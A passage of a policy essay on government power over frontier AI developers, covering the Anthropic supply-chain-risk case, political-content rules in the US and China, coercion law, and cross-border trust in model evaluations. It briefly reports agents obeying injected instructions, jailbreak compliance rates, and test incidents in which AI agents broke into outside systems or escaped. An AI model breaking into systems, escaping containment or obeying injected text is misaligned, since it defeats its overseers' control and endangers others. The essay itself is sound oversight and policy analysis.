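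The different statutes do not explain the disagreement over free speech. The majority's reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and kept negotiating with it after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon designated the company a risk only when it refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal caused the designation and dismissed Hegseth's insults as rhetoric. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation, and she did not decide the speech question.

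The timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but weaker evidence that the speech didn't matter, because the refusal was public and the Pentagon's memorandum lists the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level rose. The result also depended on who had the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech, while the appeals court looked for proof from Anthropic that speech was the cause.

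On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

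CCIA, a trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. The majority treated restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the danger, but safety reviewers normally want developers to train restrictions into their models. If the ruling survives, one part of the government could exclude a company for safeguards that another part had asked for.

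### Rules about political content

Governments can also write political demands into openly published criteria. Since July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," has applied to language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles require a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

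The Office of Management and Budget issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts for language models and collect basic documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance contains no standard questions or pass mark. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

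The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and an agency has good reason not to want such a tool. But the only ideology the order names is one its drafters oppose, and officials can disagree about whether an answer is neutral. Without a shared test, an agency could call an accurate but unwelcome answer a breach. Matched prompts with published scoring rules would make that harder.

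China's system is much more specific. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since November 2025. Developers must keep three banks of questions and meet these minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
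|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first question bank covers 31 listed risks. Some would be familiar to a Western reviewer, such as discrimination and stealing business secrets. Others are political, such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system or damaging the country's image. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The first test judges whether the model's answers to such questions are acceptable.

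Clear criteria do not protect anyone from political pressure if the criteria are political. The Chinese standard is a better-designed test than the American guidance, since a developer knows how many questions it faces and what score it needs, but it also restricts speech much more. A developer that dislikes the American order can give up federal customers and sell the same model to everyone else. The Chinese standard is formally only recommended, but regulators use it to judge filings, and a company whose filing they reject cannot legally launch the service to the public.

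The American arrangement could move closer to the Chinese one without a new law. Many developers would rather maintain one model for everyone than a separate version for the federal government, so federal contract terms may influence what the public gets. If the officials who enforce those terms also had a say in whether a model could be released, a developer would have reason to please them on both the contract and the release. A review body should leave political viewpoints out of its release criteria, and its staff should not help judge whether a model is neutral enough for the government to buy.

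### Requests that leave no public record

Published rules are at least open to argument, but governments can also make requests privately. In 2026, the Oversight Board asked 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom for records of any such requests to AI companies. It wanted to know whether the agencies had asked for users' prompts or models' responses, or had asked for a model to produce or avoid certain information or opinions, and on what legal basis. A Board member reports the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026).

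No agency provided the records. South Africa's communications department did not formally respond. Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, and did not reply after the Board narrowed it. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and rejected an appeal.

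The other 12 agencies said they did not have the information or a relevant policy. Asare-Kyei describes all the requests for information as declined, but some of those 12 may have had nothing to disclose because they had never contacted an AI company about its answers. Others may have contacted companies by phone and kept no record. The results don't show which explanation applies to which agency, and they don't cover the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how often governments ask for user data, but almost nothing is public about government requests to change what a model says.

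### When a request becomes illegal coercion

Under American law, officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to make it suppress speech. The leading early case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban anything, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because the state had suppressed books through threats without giving anyone a hearing or prompt review by a judge.

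The Court applied the same principle to regulators in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. They asked whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant factors include the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

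Suppose the official who decides when a model is cleared calls its developer to complain that the model is unfair to the president. Because the official has great power over the company, it would probably take the call as a threat even if nobody mentioned the pending review. A court could find coercion, though the official's exact words would matter. *Vullo* also helps when the government attacks a company's business instead of its speech. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited it to reject the argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech.

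The doctrine has practical limits. The developer has to sue an agency that will soon review its next model, and may decide to change a few answers instead. Users can rarely sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue over government pressure on platforms because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular removals. Even a developer that wins may not receive compensation. In 2025, an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

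### Safeguards and ways around them

Lawsuits come late, so a review law should also make political pressure harder to apply and easier to detect. It could start by letting officials delay or restrict a model only for dangers listed in the law, such as help with biological weapons. The law would expressly forbid doing so because of the company's public statements, its refusal of a government contract or the political views in its model's answers.

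An official could get around the list by stretching one of its terms. "National security" would cover almost anything, and the dispute over "otherwise manipulate" shows how much can depend on two words in a statute. The government also controls the evidence, so it could keep testing a disfavored model until it found a problem. The rules should therefore tie each ground to a published criterion and require officials to report every test they run. Londono (2026) argues more broadly in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits."

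The review body could keep a public log of who contacted it about a pending model, when, and what they asked for. This is feasible, since the Federal Communications Commission already has a similar rule. In many of its proceedings, outsiders who lobby its decision-makers must file a summary, usually within two business days. The log should cover developers and their rivals as well as politicians, and the body could delay publishing any entry that would reveal an unreleased model.

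The duty to log calls should cover everyone with a say in the decision, including White House staff, because the easiest way to avoid a log is to call someone who doesn't have to keep one. Amazon's chief executive took his concerns about Fable 5 to White House officials and the treasury secretary, so a log kept only at CAISI would not have included those calls. Even with a broader duty, a president can apply pressure in a public post, and a cautious evaluator may guess what the administration wants without a call.

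Staff also need a safe way to report interference. GAO's *CARES Act* (2023) drew on a panel of 11 experts, who discussed six disputed decisions at federal health agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. They recommended clear scientific integrity policies, written decision procedures, training and openness about any political intervention. They considered it appropriate for an elected official to ask an agency to hurry or prioritize one project, but not to distort the science behind a decision.

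One of the six cases resembles what could happen at an AI review body. By longstanding custom, the CDC did not share drafts of its weekly scientific report outside the agency. In May 2020, it began sending summaries and full drafts to outsiders, including political appointees, and one appointee asked for changes to articles for the rest of the year. The custom was unwritten, and the experts thought a written rule would have given staff something to cite when they refused. CAISI staff face a similar risk if they report informally to a White House office.

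Written procedures do not ensure that anyone will use them. A 2022 GAO report found that employees who saw possible interference had not reported it, partly because they feared retaliation or did not know how. The health department agreed to GAO's recommendations for reporting procedures that year but had not carried them out by April 2023. GAO did not test whether the experts' safeguards work. Political leaders could set up a reporting procedure but send every complaint to the person it concerns, so reports should go to someone outside the chain of command. Leaders could also make a decision without consulting the evaluators, who would then have nothing to report.

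Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are the obvious people to receive reports of political pressure, because they can demand documents and report to Congress. But they are slow. In June 2020, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health testified that the agency had ended a coronavirus research grant because it was told to. The inspector general did not report until January 2023 that the agency had not followed proper procedures. An AI review body would need a preliminary answer within weeks.

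A president can also weaken inspectors general by firing them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The White House has no inspector general, so moving CAISI officials there, as the administration planned, would put much of their work outside the jurisdiction of the Commerce Department's inspector general. Congress could also have GAO investigate such complaints, since GAO can look across agencies, though the White House may resist giving it documents.

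The last safeguard is to require officials to use a single statute, with listed grounds, evidence requirements and appeals, whenever they want to restrict a model for safety or security reasons. In one meeting in February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two nearly opposite powers, one for companies too dangerous to use and one for companies too important to do without. Trump then added a government-wide ban, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require a single legal route only for imminent catastrophic risk.

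A broader rule would still have to let the military choose its suppliers. Congress could leave agencies free to stop buying a product and to keep it out of the systems contractors build for them, but require them to use the single route for anything broader, such as a ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. An official could still avoid the statute by asking a developer to wait voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, or by threatening it with an antitrust case that has nothing to do with safety. A review law can't remove every other power a government has, but it could require officials to put any request to delay or change a model in writing within a day, and to state that the company is free to refuse. A developer that later sued under *Vullo* would have either the document or proof that an official broke the rule by not writing one.

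## Earning the trust of foreign governments

A log of officials' calls to a review body could help an American developer that sues the government. It would help a foreign government less, because that government cannot summon CAISI's director to a hearing or ask an inspector general to investigate a finding. Foreign officials have to judge an American review by what CAISI publishes and what they know of American interests.

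### Why a sound test may not convince another government

The most obvious reason to doubt a review is that the reviewer's country may gain from the result. An American report that a Chinese model is insecure helps American companies sell theirs, and a European finding against an American model may help European developers. Either finding could be correct, but a ministry in Jakarta that can't repeat the test will have trouble knowing whether it is. Reddy, writing from India, argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Washington used to present AI rules as protection for the public and now presents them as a source of national strength. Officials who share that view will expect American tests to serve national strength too.

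Secret evidence makes the suspicion hard to dispel. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published legal power to demand access to models with the classified threshold in the American executive order. RUSI accepts that government access can be legitimate and objects mainly to criteria that outsiders cannot see. Washington could share classified results with its closest intelligence partners, but most countries are not among them, and sharing would probably not help the officials who buy software for hospitals.

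A government can also fully accept a finding and still not want to depend on the model, because the country that reviewed it can cut off access. The June 2026 directive cut off every foreign national, including allies' citizens. Better testing can't remove this risk, because it comes from American law and politics.

### How allies responded to the June directive

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the US AI restrictions within two days, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be making a mistake if they did not diversify (Gillies, 2026). G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the same week. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognized the danger of frontier models but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist" (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told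 Fortune (2026) that the six G7 members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset" that access depended on nationality.

In public, European leaders mostly asked for access. The National (2026) reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe use of the best models was in everyone's "mutual interest," and that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted close coordination with Washington. The main proposal was to let "trusted partners," whether countries or companies, keep using the models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive. According to RUSI, the summit produced nothing conclusive.

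Politicians with less need to be diplomatic were blunter. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the British MP Al Carns, who complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting.

Some foreign governments were already seeking more technological independence before the directive. The EU had proposed a package to strengthen its own technology industry earlier in June, and Canada had published an AI strategy that stressed sovereignty the week before. An essay on Lawfare argues that when access can vanish overnight, other governments learn that relying on American AI is risky. It also reports that on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among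 the top models in 2026. Much of that shift probably reflects price and quality, since it began long before June. But the directive gave foreign buyers another reason to prefer models they can download and keep.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

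The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents that used R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents that used American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

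CAISI also tested for political influence and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess possible foreign influence through them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not help CAISI's reputation abroad when he announced the results, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." By that reasoning, a French ministry should avoid American models too. A foreign reader might reasonably ask whether Commerce would have published a report in which DeepSeek won, although Lutnick's statement doesn't make the 94% figure wrong.

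The method also drew objections. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), the software developer Eric Hartford argued that CAISI had found no backdoor in the models and had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service and running the model privately. The summary gives some results only as ratios. "Four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, a difference that would matter to a buyer. The claim that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance. The narrative test covered only one government's propaganda, so an American model could repeat the U.S. government's preferred claims without losing points.

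CAISI's defenders have good answers to some of these criticisms. China requires public chatbots to pass tests of political content, so CAISI had reason to expect their answers to repeat official narratives, and it gave the American models the same test. A security fault is also worth knowing about, no matter who reports it. The best answer is that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any government with enough computers can try the same jailbreak itself, though it can't check the private benchmarks that way.

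CAISI's July 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are more useful to a foreign reader. They stick to technical findings, disclose more about test conditions and leave out propaganda. Britain's institute also shares responsibility for the Kimi report. Doubt about selection remains because CAISI still publishes full reports only on Chinese models.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

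In Europe, the roles are reversed, with a foreign regulator examining two American companies over the incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) relays this account from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Those requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

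As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

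The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. This is the main legal objection, but so far it has come from outside lawyers, and neither company has publicly adopted it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

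The Act partly supports each side. It requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may arise from a model's development as well as its use, which favors the Commission. The research exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions." But the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an agent that escaped by accident very well. The answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale at the time.

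An American official could suspect the Commission's motives, just as Europeans suspect CAISI's, because the first two targets are American and the AI Office also promotes European AI. But the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so the Commission did not have to look for a pretext. American developers can also read the law, answer any charges in writing and appeal to a court. If a European developer such as Mistral has a similar incident, the Commission's response will be a better test of its fairness.

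### Huawei's evaluation center in Britain

Britain has tried to settle this kind of distrust by testing. In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior British intelligence official reported on the center every year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns.

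The oversight board's reports for 2018 to 2020 are harsh, although the center's dependence on the vendor for money and staff might have made it lenient, as the Gujarat pollution auditors were. In 2018, the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. In its next report, the board described the software of one mobile base station, which contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic, and more than 600 calls to memory-copying functions that can let attackers in. The center had also struggled for years to confirm that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks.

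British officials blamed the faults on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board had seen nothing that made it confident the plan would work. The center probably stayed honest because the government oversaw it closely and Huawei needed British approval to keep selling.

In January 2020, knowing all this, British ministers decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In May, the United States barred chipmakers from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a license. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and that the Centre could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment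 from the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove their existing equipment. The ministers were also under pressure from the US government and from members of their own party.

The center did its job well, and Britain excluded Huawei for another reason. The center's engineers could find bad code, and operators could act on those findings, but the engineers could not determine what a future update would do, whether Chinese law might make Huawei help China's intelligence services, or whether the company could still get chips. AI evaluators face the same limits. They can measure how well a model hacks, but they can't predict what the developer's home government will later demand of it. Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because a buyer who keeps the files has a version that nobody else can update or withdraw.

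### Whether American developers may share models abroad

A foreign government could check American findings if American developers gave it their models. The White House has not published a rule on this. Axios reported that when officials went over the new framework with companies in August 2026, it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The framework requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the U.S. government's 30-day review, so a foreign reviewer would at least need compatible arrangements.

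In September, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US had reviewed them, "because they're American companies," according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

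The administration then changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI's later tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 are consistent with that report. But two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

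American developers can probably share unreleased models with Britain for now, because the administration has said it doesn't mind. Nothing public indicates whether they could do the same with Japan, Canada or the EU.

If the US takes its full 30 days first, a foreign reviewer gets no time before release unless the developer delays the launch. The White House could avoid this by letting approved foreign review bodies start on the same day as the American evaluators, and by publishing a list of those bodies with security conditions.

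### Joint testing by the network of institutes

The main forum for shared testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it about a year later. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions in AI measurement.

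In its first exercise, a small trial in 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, tendency to make up answers and performance in several languages. They mostly wanted to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model.

In the second, larger exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI model that scored the answers, so a country that relied on the AI's scores alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well the safeguards worked in its own language.

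The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The published account focuses on how to run such tests and does not rank the models. It names nine participants, which do not include the United States.

These exercises are good training, and the language results are also useful because a single institute would have trouble finding native speakers of ten languages who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. But the network has not yet shown that its members can agree on the kind of result that would keep a model off the market. Sam Altman asked the G7 leaders for a more ambitious international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartially analyze what models can do.

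Smaller agreements may move faster. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain, many of them set up with British help, so other pairs of countries could copy the arrangement.

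### Replication by a second country

A separate test by a second country is stronger evidence than a joint one, because partners who share a test setup also share its mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done something close to this for Chinese models. In its own hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These results support CAISI's finding that Chinese models are behind, but the current gap is hard to describe as domination.

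Britain is a close American ally, so its agreement will not convince everyone. Confirmation from Brazil or India would be more convincing in much of the world. Either country could download the Chinese models and run the tests without permission, but testing closed American models would require the developer's cooperation and probably the US government's consent. The findings about Chinese models are therefore the easiest for foreigners to check, and they are also the ones CAISI has the strongest motive to exaggerate.

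Two laboratories rarely get exactly the same score, so they need a rule for deciding whether they agree. Laboratories in other fields often divide the difference between their results by the combined uncertainty:

*E* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x* is each laboratory's result and *U* is the half-width of its 95% interval. A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement.

Suppose an American and a Brazilian laboratory test the same model, each on 200 tasks drawn at random from the same pool, and it scores 62% in one and 55% in the other. Their error margins are about 6.7 and 6.9 points, so *E* is 7/9.6, or about 0.73, and the laboratories agree. With 2,000 tasks each and the same scores, *E* would be about 2.3 and they would disagree. Laboratories agree more easily when their measurements are imprecise, so a recognition agreement should also set a maximum error margin.

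### Mutual recognition through accreditation

Repeating every test in every country would waste scarce expertise. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results from another country's approved laboratories. Most such agreements rely on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid, its records are complete and it manages threats to its impartiality. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, compare them with those of other laboratories.

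A national accreditation body checks laboratories for specific tests, so a laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in water but not arsenic. Accreditation bodies in other countries then check the national body. Under an arrangement dating from 2000, bodies that pass accept each other's accredited laboratories as equivalent.

For AI, a laboratory might be accredited to run only one version of one hacking test. Starting with such a narrow scope would be sensible, because some AI tests are much more repeatable than others. The ratings below are rough judgments.

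| Test | Would a second laboratory get the same result? | Ready for recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically scored questions, fixed model version | Usually, within the error margin | Yes |
| Hacking tasks with fixed tools and computing budget | Often, if the setups match | Soon, for well-specified tasks |
| A fixed set of known jailbreaks | Often, though the set dates quickly | Soon, with frequent updates |
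| Open-ended search for new jailbreaks | Depends on the evaluators' skill and time | No |
| Help with biological weapons | Hard to establish, since much of the material is secret | No |
| Whether a model behaves the same when it suspects a test | Small changes in the prompt can alter the result | No |

The tests that matter most for a release decision are mostly in the bottom half. Even for the simpler tests, laboratories would first have to agree on details of setup and scoring. Otherwise, their results could differ for unexplained reasons, as the two published exploit scores for GLM-5.2 do.

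Accreditation also doesn't settle questions of motive. A laboratory can measure well while its government decides which models it tests and which results it publishes. In the US, NIST runs one of the main laboratory accreditation programs and is also CAISI's parent, so CAISI would be more likely to convince foreign governments if it got accreditation from a body outside the Commerce Department.

Two older agreements suggest that earning this trust might be slow. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognize each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls. In 2014, they limited recognition mostly to basic evaluations and to evaluations against jointly written requirements, so governments still largely rely on their own evaluators for the deepest tests. The US and the EU agreed in 1998 to work toward recognizing each other's inspections of drug factories, but the system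 did not cover human medicines from every EU country until 2019. Regulators first had to confirm, country by country, that one another's inspectors were competent.

The EU's AI Act already allows foreign bodies to carry out conformity assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU. This provision covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, but not general-purpose models.

Three or four countries with capable institutes could begin with an agreement covering one or two automatically scored tests of frontier models. Each country would accept the others' scores for a stated model version and repeat a random share of the tests, but could reject a result if it published its reasons. Each would still make its own decisions about release, since Japan and Canada, for example, could accept the same score and disagree about how much risk is acceptable.
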